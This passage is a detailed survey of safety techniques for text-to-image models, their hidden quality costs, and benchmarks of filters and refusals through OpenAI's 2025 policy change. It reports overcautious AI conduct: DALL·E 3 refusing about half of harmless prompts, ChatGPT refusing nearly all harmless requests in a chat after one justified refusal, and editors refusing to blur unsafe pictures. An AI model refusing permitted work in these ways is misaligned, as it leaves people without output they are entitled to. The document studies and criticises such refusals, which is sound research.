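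CLIPScore also gives little help in finding which types of prompt the damage affects. Yousaf and colleagues calculated it separately for each type and found that DES scored about the same on food as on everything else, so DES's scores alone gave no reason to suspect a problem with food. They did not give the untouched model's score for each type, so the food score may have started higher and fallen.

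Food was also the worst category for MACE, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, so the problem is not unique to DES. The paper doesn't explain why. Many food words double as sexual slang, which may bring food close to the prompts that these methods try to move, but nobody has tested that.

DES worsens the results of long, detailed prompts more than those of short ones like "a dog". Yousaf and colleagues took 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words and had GPT-4o judge the pictures. The untouched model scored 56.1 and DES scored 44.5, about a fifth lower.

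### Prompts that crowd together

Yousaf and colleagues suspected that DES and similar methods squeeze harmless prompts together in the text encoder's space. They measured this as the spread of $B$ prompts, whose encoded forms $z^{(i)}$ all have length 1:

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|z^{(i)}-\bar z\big\|^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of the encoded prompts, so the spread $S$ is their average squared distance from $\bar z$. The ratio of the spread after safety training to the spread before is below 1 if the encoded prompts have moved closer together.

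An encoder that uses only two numbers per prompt might represent "two cups" as (0.6, 0.8) and "three cups" as (0.6, −0.8). Their average is (0.6, 0), and each lies 0.8 away from it, so the spread is 0.8², or 0.64. If safety training moves the prompts to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the average becomes (0.8, 0), each lies 0.6 away, and the spread falls to 0.36. The ratio of the new spread to the old is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. The unchanged drawing network now receives more similar numbers for the two prompts, so it is more likely to draw the wrong number of cups.

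DES had a ratio of 0.80 over all the TIFA prompts and 0.68 for food prompts, where a lower ratio means that the prompts crowded together more. AdvUnlearn, whose TIFA score fell far more than that of DES, had an overall ratio of about 0.72. Within DES, the types of prompt that crowded together most also had the largest falls in TIFA score, with a correlation of −0.86 between the ratio and the fall.

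Prompts can also change neighbours without crowding. The closest prompt to "three golden retrievers" should be something like "three dogs", and "cat" should be far away. The researchers listed each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after safety training, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If four of five neighbours remain, the result is 4/6, or 0.67, and if three remain, it is 3/7, or 0.43. DES averaged 0.52. The correlation between this measure and the loss was −0.90, slightly stronger than for crowding.

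These correlations come from 11 types of prompt and a handful of methods, and a third factor could explain them. For example, a heavier intervention might both distort the encoder and make the pictures worse, without the distortion causing the worse pictures. A better test is to prevent the distortion and see whether the pictures improve.

### Keeping the prompts apart

SAGE adds two terms to the DES objective:

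$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAGE}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DES}}+\lambda_s\max(0,\,S_0-S_\theta)+\lambda_l\,(1-\rho)$$

The first new term penalises the encoder whenever its spread $S_\theta$ falls below the original spread $S_0$. The second uses $\rho$, the correlation between the old and new similarities of each harmless prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, which is 1 when the relative similarities are preserved.

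With both terms, TIFA rose to 75.4, compared with 76.3 for the original model, and the food score recovered to 83.5. The 0.9-point gap could be chance, since each prompt produced only one image. The unsafe output rate over all five sets stayed at 1.2%, compared with 67.6% for the original model. SAGE also recovered most of DES's loss on the long prompts, scoring 53.0.

Testing the added terms separately helps to identify the cause. Keeping only the spread raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and keeping only the neighbours raised it to 76.0, higher than both together. Crowding is therefore probably the smaller part of the explanation, although keeping the neighbours may also reduce crowding. Yousaf and colleagues preferred the combination because it was safer, at 1.2% unsafe compared with 1.7% for the neighbour term alone.

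Preserving the neighbourhoods exactly would have weakened the safeguard more, because the original encoder's arrangement of harmless prompts carries some association with nudity, and restoring the arrangement tends to restore that association. SAGE avoids much of this by comparing neighbourhoods after adding the nudity direction to every prompt. In a smaller test without that step, the unsafe rate rose from 1.1% to 4.3%. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) treats such entanglement between concepts as a limit on what erasure can achieve. The limit seems mild for SAGE, at least with nudity and everyday prompts, but TIFA has no category for harmless subjects close to nudity, where the entanglement is likely to be strongest.

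### A safety method that improved the score

Two months before Yousaf and colleagues' paper, Kumar, Deria and colleagues reported that safety training made Stable Diffusion 1.4 better at following prompts. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program draws pictures, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The score comes from HPSv2, a CLIP-style model trained on people's preferences between pictures. Before training, the researchers encode a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and a few sexually explicit ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a safe direction $v$. If a prompt's encoded form $z_T$ points away from $v$, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts it:

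$$z_T'=\frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\|z_T+\alpha v\|},\qquad r=z_I\cdot z_T'$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.5, $z_I$ is the encoded picture and $r$ is the reward. For a harmless prompt, the reward is $z_I\cdot z_T$. The generator still receives the original request for a nude, but the reward is higher for a picture that fits a cleaned-up version of that request.

The program draws 16 pictures for each prompt and compares them with one another:

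$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\sigma+\delta}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With only four pictures and rewards of 0.20, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.28, the values of $A_k$ would be about −1.3, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.3. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_k A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\big)\big]$$

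where $\rho_k$ now stands for how much likelier the updated model is than the previous one to take the same drawing step. The model becomes likelier to draw the third and fourth pictures and less likely to draw the first two, and the clipping keeps each change small. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting too far.

The choice of reward strongly affects the results. When the reward only penalized resemblance to unsafe prompts, the generator learned to draw shapeless images that matched no prompt. Almost none were unsafe, but FID, for which lower is better, rose from 91 to 167.

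The paper's two headline safety results come from different versions of the model. The main version reduced the number of NudeNet detections from 646 to 31 and the share of inappropriate pictures of any kind from 48.9% to 18.07%. Another version, which put more weight on avoiding unsafe phrases, reduced detections to 15 but left 33.43% of pictures inappropriate.

To test usefulness, Kumar, Deria and colleagues ran GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts that check objects, counts, colours and positions. The score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Yousaf and colleagues also ran GenEval but left out two tasks on which Stable Diffusion 1.4 nearly always fails. Averaging the four tasks that both papers report makes their results comparable:

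| Model | Tested by | One object | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Yousaf and colleagues | 98.1 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 73.4 | 60.8 |
| Untouched | Kumar, Deria and colleagues | 97.8 | 39.7 | 31.6 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| RECE | Yousaf and colleagues | 96.6 | 27.5 | 30.9 | 70.0 | 56.2 |
| RECE | Kumar, Deria and colleagues | 94.7 | 27.0 | 29.7 | 71.0 | 55.6 |
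| DES | Yousaf and colleagues | 96.6 | 30.1 | 31.3 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| SAGE | Yousaf and colleagues | 97.2 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 59.8 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, nudity prompts only | Kumar, Deria and colleagues | 96.9 | 43.9 | 35.0 | 78.2 | 63.5 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, with composition prompts | Kumar, Deria and colleagues | 99.1 | 61.4 | 30.0 | 76.3 | 66.7 |

The two groups' results agree closely for the untouched model and for RECE, so different measurements cannot explain why one reports losses and the other a gain. The training prompts explain much more. SafeDiffusion-R1 was trained on 1,900 prompts about nudity and over 7,100 prompts much like GenEval's, which ask for particular objects, colours and positions. Most of the gain was in drawing two objects together, and counting got slightly worse.

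The results therefore don't conflict. Yousaf and colleagues measured how much safety training worsens a model when nothing else improves it, while SafeDiffusion-R1 combined safety training with practice at following prompts. Training a copy with the same reward and composition prompts but no nudity prompts would help separate the two effects by showing whether it scored even higher. Kumar, Deria and colleagues don't report such a copy.

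The version trained only on nudity prompts is more informative. It scored 44.12% on the full GenEval, two points above the untouched model. With 2,212 images, that rise could be chance, but a large loss would have shown. The model probably avoided such a loss partly because the reward measures how well the whole picture fits the prompt, even when the prompt is unsafe. Changing the drawing network while leaving the text encoder unchanged cannot explain this alone, since MACE does the same and its score fell sharply.

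SafeDiffusion-R1's FID, however, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. The researchers attribute this to training on generated pictures, which differ from the reference photographs. This is plausible, but the worse FID may also reflect a loss of realism, which GenEval doesn't measure. DES had better FID and worse composition, while SafeDiffusion-R1 had the reverse, so developers need both kinds of score to judge how much a safeguard reduces a model's usefulness.

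### Steering only when a prompt looks unsafe

Fine-tuning changes the model for everyone, including people who would never ask for a nude. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and intervene while a picture forms. *Safe Latent Diffusion* did this early on by adding a correction $\gamma$ to the usual guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,t)+\eta\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon(z_t,t)-\gamma\big]$$

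The correction points towards a fixed description of unsafe content, so subtracting it moves the picture away from that content. It is applied only where the prompt is already moving the picture towards such content. In Yousaf and colleagues' tests, this lowered the TIFA score by 2.4 points, about half as much as DES did, but 20.8% of pictures for sexual prompts were still unsafe.

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) edit only the prompts that seem unsafe, before they reach the image generator. They found that the marker CLIP adds at the end of a prompt represents the meaning of the whole prompt, and that the numbers for this marker form separate clusters for safe and unsafe prompts. A small network uses these numbers to give each prompt a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, the program tries removing different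 words until the score reaches 0.8 and the remaining text still resembles the original. The user then gets a safe picture based on the remaining words, instead of the refusal or black square an ordinary filter would give.

This design avoids most of the hidden quality loss because a prompt that passes produces the same picture it would have produced anyway. The network wrongly flagged only 0.15% of everyday captions in one test and 0.70% in another. Its training data included harmless prompts with suspicious words, such as one about bridesmaids' dresses in nude tones. A false alarm removes some words from the prompt and may lead to a puzzling picture, but it doesn't block the whole request. However, people may not notice the change, which was also a problem with Gemini's silent corrections.

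SafeGuider's safety is harder to judge. Its headline figure for sexual prompts, 5.48%, is the share that the network classified as safe. It doesn't count nudity in the pictures drawn from edited prompts. When Qi and colleagues inspected the pictures, SafeGuider had removed 83% of the nudity that a detector found in the untouched model's output, compared with 81% for ESD. SafeGuider also adds about 12 seconds to a generation time of 65 seconds in their set-up, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave it out.

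### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer generators can write legible text on signs and T-shirts, including slurs. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark for testing whether safeguards prevent this. It combines 218 prompt templates, such as a little panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive words, each paired with a harmless one. The paper says models can produce such text inadvertently, but its prompts spell out the words, so the benchmark measures requested output.

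Safeguards designed for naked or violent scenes mostly failed to catch offensive text in pictures. Stable Diffusion's old safety checker caught between 27% and 46% of these pictures, depending on the generator. Extracting the text and passing it to a language filter caught 50% to 91%. The filter missed many of the rest because the text had spelling mistakes, though a person would still understand it.

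Changing the model did no better, because it garbled harmless words too. The researchers counted how many letters one would have to add, remove or change to turn the closest text in the picture into the requested word. AURA, a method developed for language models that dampens the parts of a network most active in toxic text, raised this count by 2.6 for offensive words and 2.2 for harmless ones on Stable Diffusion 3. Safe-CLIP's published changes on this measure don't match its before-and-after figures, but on a simpler count that compares the word with all the text in the picture, Safe-CLIP added 7.9 errors for offensive words and 6.6 for harmless ones. ESD isn't compatible with Stable Diffusion 3, so the researchers tried it on version 1.4, which could barely render words even without ESD.

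Their own remedy trains on pairs of nearly identical pictures, one with an offensive word and the other with a harmless one. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|w(t)\,\big(f_\theta(x_t,t,c)-x^*\big)\big\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is the offensive picture with noise added, $c$ the encoded offensive prompt, $x^*$ the harmless version and $f_\theta$ the network's guess at the finished picture. The weight $w(t)$ gives more importance to the steps at which text becomes clear. The program changes only the few layers that draw text. An earlier version of the paper (2025) had retrained the text encoder, but the published version reports that this consistently worked less well.

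People who then looked at pictures from before and after the change recognised 79% of the offensive words before it and 27% after. Recognition of harmless words also fell, from 83% to 55%. The paper describes this as preserving harmless text, which is generous when people could not recognise nearly half the harmless words after the change. A shop owner who wants a poster would probably prefer the original generator, even if it occasionally produced a slur.

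### Several categories, and newer models

Most of this research concerns nudity. Yousaf and colleagues also trained SAGE on 8,931 pairs of prompts about violence and illegal acts, and tested it on six categories, including hate and self-harm. An automatic judge rated 30.1% of the pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 as unsafe, compared with 1.4% after training. For violence alone, the rate fell from 41.9% to 2.7%.

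The broader safeguard seems to reduce the model's usefulness more. Its CLIPScore was 24.9, compared with 26.5 for the untouched model and 25.5 for DES when it lost 4.7 points on TIFA. Yousaf and colleagues give no TIFA score for this version, so they judge it only by the kind of measure they warn against. If the rough ratio of four TIFA points to one CLIPScore point holds, the loss would be about six TIFA points. Their example directions for this version are "nudity", "blood" and "politics", so a developer would want to know whether the model could still draw a blood donation or an election rally.

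SafeDiffusion-R1's unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity, but the training also reduced other kinds of inappropriate pictures. For violent prompts, their share fell from 46.3% to 17.3%. This figure can't be compared with SAGE's result, which looks much stronger, because the two papers report very different results for the original model. For hateful prompts, its share of inappropriate pictures was 20.4% in one paper and 44.2% in the other, even though both used the same prompt set, the same judge and nearly identical versions of Stable Diffusion.

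Safeguards can also conflict when combined, because suppressing one kind of content may increase another. Yousaf and colleagues leave this problem for future work and cite a 2026 paper on it by Xiang and colleagues. *Mosaic* (2026) combines safeguards by blending the adjustments for several concepts during generation.

The evidence also comes mostly from old models. Yousaf and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, and SafeDiffusion-R1 is a version of 1.4. SAGE did noticeably worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on 1.4. Its TIFA score fell from 79.1 to 75.7, and 12.2% of pictures across the five prompt sets were still unsafe. AlignGuard, a rival method, kept about the same quality but left 36.5% unsafe.

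Newer generators are harder to treat in this way. Many are flow models, which rules out ESD in its original form, and some have two or three text encoders, so if only CLIP is retrained, the others may still convey the unwanted meaning. Qi and colleagues adapted SafeGuider to FLUX.1, which has two encoders, by training a second recogniser. The adapted version let through 6.4% of sexual prompts and left CLIPScore unchanged on everyday captions. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL, but only against offensive text. Companies do fine-tune current models against sexual images, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2, but none of these papers measures how much that worsens a model's counting of cups or its pictures of food.

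## Benchmarks of filters: harmless prompts refused, harmful prompts let through

Companies that run an image generator on their own servers usually put filters around it, whether or not they have also modified the model. A filter's mistakes are easier to measure than a slight decline in the quality of food pictures, because each mistake is either a needless refusal or a picture the filter should have blocked. Counting both kinds requires a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming enough to mislead a filter. Cheng and colleagues built OVERT, the first large benchmark of this kind, in 2025.

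### Prompts that only sound harmful

The benchmark draws on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for testing language models, for harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to destroy misconceptions about a product. GPT-4o sorted these into nine categories, and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned them into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, the original questions were too mild or too odd, so Gemini wrote new prompts from examples. The finished set includes requests for James Bond's driving record, a production of Macbeth with a bloody dagger, and a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft.

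The conversion sometimes turned a harmless question into a harmful request. For example, a question about what forgery involves became a request for a picture of someone forging a signature on a cheque. The researchers used Gemini to screen the results. Two of them checked 100 prompts in each category and agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category. Finally, the researchers gave each prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model, and kept only the 4,600 harmless prompts that it refused often enough.

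To create the harmful set, Gemini made harmless prompts harmful with as few changes as possible. For example, a dagger on stage became a dagger beside a body at a crime scene. After more screening, 1,785 prompts remained. The researchers read 200 of them and judged 4.5% to be harmless.

Refusal rates on OVERT overstate how often people are refused in ordinary use, because another model had already refused each of its harmless prompts at least once. The selection also distorts comparisons between categories, since a prompt about sexual content needed one refusal in eight to qualify, while a prompt about illegal activities needed eight in eight. A filter that works equally well on both categories would therefore probably look worse on illegal activities.

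### What five systems refused

Cheng and colleagues ran 1,800 of the harmless prompts and all the harmful ones through systems from 2023 and 2024. They tested DALL·E 3 twice, once through OpenAI's developer interface (API) and once on the web, where they entered 100 prompts per category by hand. They counted a harmful prompt as handled safely if the system refused it or produced a harmless image.

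| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, web | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

The results by category largely depend on what each filter checks. Stable Diffusion's filter checks the finished picture for sexual concepts. It blocked 16.5% of the harmful sexual prompts and hardly anything else.

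FLUX1.1 Pro also relied on checking the finished picture, but its check was broader. It refused 97% of the harmful violent prompts and 86.5% of the harmless ones, presumably because a bloody dagger looks much the same on a stage and at a crime scene. It refused only 10% of harmful prompts about people's private information, since a picture of a document seldom looks dangerous. The researchers set its safety tolerance to the lowest level, so a customer using a higher setting might see fewer refusals.

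Through the API, DALL·E 3 used a language model to check the prompt and a filter to check the picture. The language model helps when the harm lies in the prompt's meaning. In the category for organisations' information, DALL·E 3 refused 77% of harmful prompts and 22% of harmless ones, such as a request to show Buckingham Palace's opening hours. Imagen 3 also filtered both text and pictures, but in that category it refused only 33% of harmful prompts, along with 17.5% of harmless ones. It was strictest about sex, refusing every harmful prompt and 68% of the harmless ones, which included a school nurse with pamphlets on safe sex.

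The web version of DALL·E 3 refused 88% of the harmless prompts about individuals. Cheng and colleagues guessed that it used the same filters as the API, with stricter settings for the general public.

In the illegal activities category, the web version of DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. For example, a harmless prompt for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin-smuggling routes was refused, while its harmful counterpart, which asked for people in a dim warehouse charting such routes on a map, produced a picture. Cheng and colleagues suspect a serious flaw in the filters. Their selection of prompts may also have contributed, because Chameleon had refused each harmless prompt in this category eight times out of eight, while the harmful versions had not been screened this way. It is also debatable whether the warehouse prompt is harmful,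 since it could describe a still from a crime film.

The safety figures depend heavily on whether the three automatic judges saw the prompt. When they saw only the picture, the share of harmful prompts judged to be handled safely rose from 57.5% to 83.7% for Imagen 3 and from 19.5% to 70.7% for Stable Diffusion. For example, a picture of people around a table of blueprints looks harmless unless one knows that the prompt described an arson plot. It is debatable whether such a picture does any harm without its caption, and an output filter that checks only the image is unlikely to catch it.

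### Is the trade-off fixed?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that there is a "fundamental trade-off" between safety and usefulness, because systems that handled more harmful prompts safely also refused more harmless ones. They report a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the systems identically. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.836 among language models.

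The correlation is weaker than it looks. It seems to come from 20 points, one for each system in each of four broad groups of prompts. If the five systems are ranked by their averages in the table, the correlation is only 0.7. It becomes negative without the most and the least cautious system, because DALL·E 3's API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and handled more harmful ones safely. Compared with Imagen, it refused 10.6 percentage points fewer harmless prompts and handled 9.9 points more harmful ones safely. Its lead on safety persists when the judges don't see the prompts, but Imagen and FLUX both handled more of the harmful prompts about discrimination and violence safely.

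Any single filter involves a trade-off, because making it stricter blocks more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. If the web version of DALL·E 3 is the API version with stricter settings, the change raised safety by 15 points and refusals of harmless prompts by 33 points. Replacing the filter with a more accurate one, however, can improve both figures. A correlation across products mostly reflects which filters companies had and how strictly they set them, so it can't show the best trade-off achievable.

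Later tests of filters support this. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compared seven detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their own, CSTI, compares the model's internal activations with and without the prompt after 5, 10 and 15 of the 50 drawing steps. A simple linear classifier turns the summarised differences into a risk score $s$. To choose a threshold, the researchers score $n$ harmless prompts and calculate

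$$p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where $s_i$ are the harmless prompts' scores and $\#$ counts how many are at least as high as $s$. CSTI stops the picture if $p(s)$ is 0.075 or less. With 200 harmless prompts, that means no more than 14 of them scored as high. This limits false alarms only if later harmless prompts resemble those 200, which alarming ones like OVERT's may not.

The table shows how many nudity and violence prompts from the I2P set each detector caught when it flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last column shows how many of 1,600 harmless OVERT prompts each detector flagged in a separate test.

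| Detector | What it examines | Nudity caught | Violence caught | Harmless OVERT prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | prompt | 10.9% | 20.5% | 38.4% |
| GuardT2I | prompt | 50.3% | 17.3% | 32.5% |
| Latent Guard | prompt | 20.2% | 19.3% | 16.4% |
| Wukong | forming picture | 86.7% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| IGD | forming picture | 96.8% | 77.3% | 15.8% |
| DAG | forming picture | 87.1% | 23.3% | 7.8% |
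| CSTI | forming picture | 98.5% | 83.1% | 5.3% |

Here the detectors that caught more harmful prompts tended to flag fewer harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about −0.75 between average catch rate and false-alarm rate. CSTI's lead calls for some caution, since Li and colleagues designed it and adapted all the trainable detectors on 200 OVERT prompts before the second test. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, CSTI flagged 8.25% of the harmless prompts, slightly more than DAG did.

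### A benchmark with only harmful prompts

T2I-RiskyPrompt, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used to compare open-weight models, covers more kinds of content than I2P but contains no harmless prompts. Its six categories are pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity, divided into 14 subcategories. The researchers gathered 12,251 prompts from older collections, from descriptions of copyrighted images and from GPT-4o. They reworded the prompts for clarity, removed near-duplicates, checked the categories by hand and kept 6,432. For each prompt, they also recorded what makes the picture risky, to guide the automatic judge. The definition of risk is broad enough that a surreal portrait of Donald Trump counts as politically sensitive.

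They tested five filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, drawing two pictures per prompt and counting a failure if either showed the risky content.

| Filter | All categories | Explicit pornography | Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 67.6% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% | 1.3% | 26.1% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 67.0% |
| Q16, a general image classifier | 51.0% | 83.4% | 18.0% |
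| All four together | 8.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Zhang and colleagues infer that risk is easier to detect in prompts than in images. The two image classifiers do each catch images the other misses, so combining them makes sense. But the researchers had compiled the winning keyword list for these same categories, and the benchmark can't measure how often it blocks harmless prompts. A list that blocks every prompt containing "blood" would do well here but badly on OVERT, where a blood-stained prop is harmless.

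Zhang and colleagues compared nine ways to change or steer the model and report a significant trade-off between protection and picture quality. The strongest evidence is MACE, which cut the failure rate for violence from 74.2% to 1.1% but lowered CLIPScore from 30.97 to 25.08. TRCE, a newer fine-tuning method, had a failure rate of 11.4% for violence and kept CLIPScore at 30.48. Its failure rate was far lower than MACE's for explicit pornography (3.2% against 19.0%) but higher for illegal activities (40.1% against 15.3%).

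Other results also show that a better method can improve both safety and usefulness. For pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities, TRCE had lower failure rates than the model-editing methods UCE and SPEED, as well as better FID and CLIPScore. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because several of the benchmark's creators also developed TRCE, and FID and CLIPScore can fail to reflect damage to particular subjects. Copyrighted content was hard for every method to remove. TRCE failed on 15.7% of those prompts and MACE on 28.1%, perhaps because cartoon characters and logos have so little in common that no single correction removes them.

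### Rewriting the prompt or repairing the picture

A provider can also try to avoid refusals by rewording prompts. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini reword OVERT's harmless prompts before sending them to three of the systems. Gemini sometimes added a reassuring context, such as education, and sometimes replaced the alarming words with vaguer ones. People then judged whether each reworded prompt still meant the same as the original.

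| | Sexual content | Illegal activities |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts that kept their meaning | 66.2% | 44.0% |
| Refused by Imagen 3, before and after | 68.0% → 50.5% | 48.0% → 2.0% |
| Refused by DALL·E 3 on the web, before and after | 36.5% → 7.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% |
| Refused by FLUX1.1 Pro, before and after | 62.0% → 41.9% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Fewer refusals did not always help users. Before the prompts were rewritten, Imagen drew a picture for 52% of those about illegal activities. Afterwards it drew one for 98%, but at most 44% could match what the user had asked for.

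Commercial systems rewrite ordinary prompts too, often without showing the new wording. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that this step added a narrow, stereotyped vocabulary to prompts for everyday scenes set outside the West. In models that don't rewrite prompts themselves, the rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures than the originals.

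Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, trained a model to inspect a finished picture, explain what breaks the rules and redraw the offending part, several times if necessary. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model raised the share of safe pictures for two sets of harmful prompts from 85.3% to 94.4%, while CLIPScore fell only from 33.6 to 32.6. A method that edited prompts reached 96.9%, but its CLIPScore fell to 25.1.

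The paper reports a false-positive rate on OVERT of 0.13% for SafeEditor, 10.5% for LlavaGuard and 31.4% for ImageGuard, another image filter. The comparison favours SafeEditor because an error counts only if SafeEditor still rejects the picture after three rounds of editing, so a harmless picture that it alters needlessly and then accepts is not counted. GuardT2I's rate also varied between tests, from 0.83% of harmless prompts flagged in this one to 32.5% in the one by Li and colleagues. A filter's false-positive rate therefore means little without its settings and the definition of an error.

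### Tests of newer systems

More recent tests show how much refusal rates depend on the choice of harmless prompts. Urman and colleagues used 280 everyday scenes, such as a living room, and versions of each scene set in particular countries, for 8,960 prompts in all. DALL·E 3 blocked 1.7% of them, GPT Image 1.5 blocked 1.2% and Imagen 4 blocked none. They retried each refused prompt up to five times, so first attempts must have failed somewhat more often. Even so, DALL·E 3's rate is about a tenth of its 18.5% on OVERT. The blocked prompts were disproportionately political scenes in non-Western or authoritarian countries.

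Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested systems that edit uploaded pictures. They paired 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine instructions, such as adjusting the brightness, blurring sensitive details or adding unsafe elements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 10.9% of harmless edits to the safe pictures, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini refused 7.0%. Many of the safe pictures touched on risky themes without breaking any rule. On 200 ordinary photographs, the rates fell to 3.6% and 0.7%. Both systems also refused about a fifth of the requests to blur or tone down an unsafe picture, although these edits would have reduced the harm.

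Whether these editors refused a request depended much more on the instruction than on the picture. They refused 87.1% and 81.6% of instructions with unsafe intent, but only 24.2% and 22.4% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether editors should refuse the neutral edits, since brightening a violent photograph creates no new violence.

Two further benchmarks cover the same two models from 2026. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for harmless scenes that tend to evoke stereotypes, such as a person sprinting on a track. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for pictures that are harmful because of how they can be used, including forged documents, fake interfaces and dangerous instructions.

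| Model | Harmless scenes that produced no picture | Harmful-use requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image 2 | 0.3% | 5.4% |

Google's model did worse on both measures, which a fixed trade-off between safety and usefulness would not predict. The two columns come from different tests, and the first may include technical failures as well as refusals. GPT Image 2 still refuses some harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of tools for interactive stories, records that the model refused to draw a game map for an escape from a mental hospital.

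Tests that use single prompts can also miss refusals that depend on the conversation. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) asked ChatGPT in November 2025 to remove a watermark from a photograph, and it correctly refused. It then refused 116 of 120 requests for harmless pictures, such as a coffee cup on a table, in the same chats. It refused none of 40 such requests in new chats. Starting a new chat was the only reliable remedy.

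Newer tests gave less encouraging results on harmful prompts. Zhu and colleagues found that 11 generators refused only 2.45% of them on average. On a sample of 500 harmful pictures, existing safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44%. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 check separately whether each picture had relevant content, presented it in a usable form and would cause substantial harm, with an exception for contexts that neutralise the harm. This caught 90.8%, compared with 62.6% when the same model applied a general safety policy.

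Neither version flagged any of 200 harmless pictures of the same types, so the extra detection did not measurably increase false alarms. But a filter with a true false-positive rate of about 1.5% could also make no errors on 200 pictures. If one picture in a thousand were harmful, such a filter would block more than 16 harmless pictures for every harmful one it caught.

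## ChatGPT's image generator and its layers of checks, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI can test ChatGPT's image generator against its own rules and on the kinds of request its users send, while outside researchers have to invent their test prompts and can only guess at many of a company's rules. OpenAI has published some of its results, including a detailed set in March 2025, when a generator built into the GPT-4o model replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. It loosened many of its rules at the same time, so the results also give some idea of how well a company can enforce narrower rules.

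### Fewer blanket refusals

DALL·E 3 had refused about half of OVERT's harmless prompts when used on the web, and OpenAI wanted the model's successor to refuse less. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described a shift from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025).

Jang argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what people may create, and that users regularly find good uses nobody at the company had thought of. Broad bans feel safe to the people who write them because the harm they prevent is easier to imagine than the jokes, lessons and designs they also prevent. Jang also thought it wrong to demand that people justify such everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases, and said OpenAI could now loosen its rules because its technical controls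 had become more precise.

The biggest change was that OpenAI now allowed pictures of adult public figures, whom it had tried to stop DALL·E from drawing at all. These pictures were still subject to its rules on sex, violence, hate and other harms, and public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI said this made room for history, satire and political speech. The earlier rules had also led to refusals of requests such as making someone in a picture heavier, and Jang thought these refusals implied that being heavy was offensive. Users could now generate swastikas in educational or critical contexts. OpenAI generally allowed fictional violence but still tried to block photorealistic gore in some contexts.

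Other rules stayed strict or became stricter. OpenAI continued to block erotic pictures and had extra safeguards against sexual fakes of real people. Its rules on this were stricter than xAI's for Grok. OpenAI also blocked imitations of living artists' styles, and at launch it did not let users edit realistic photographs of children.

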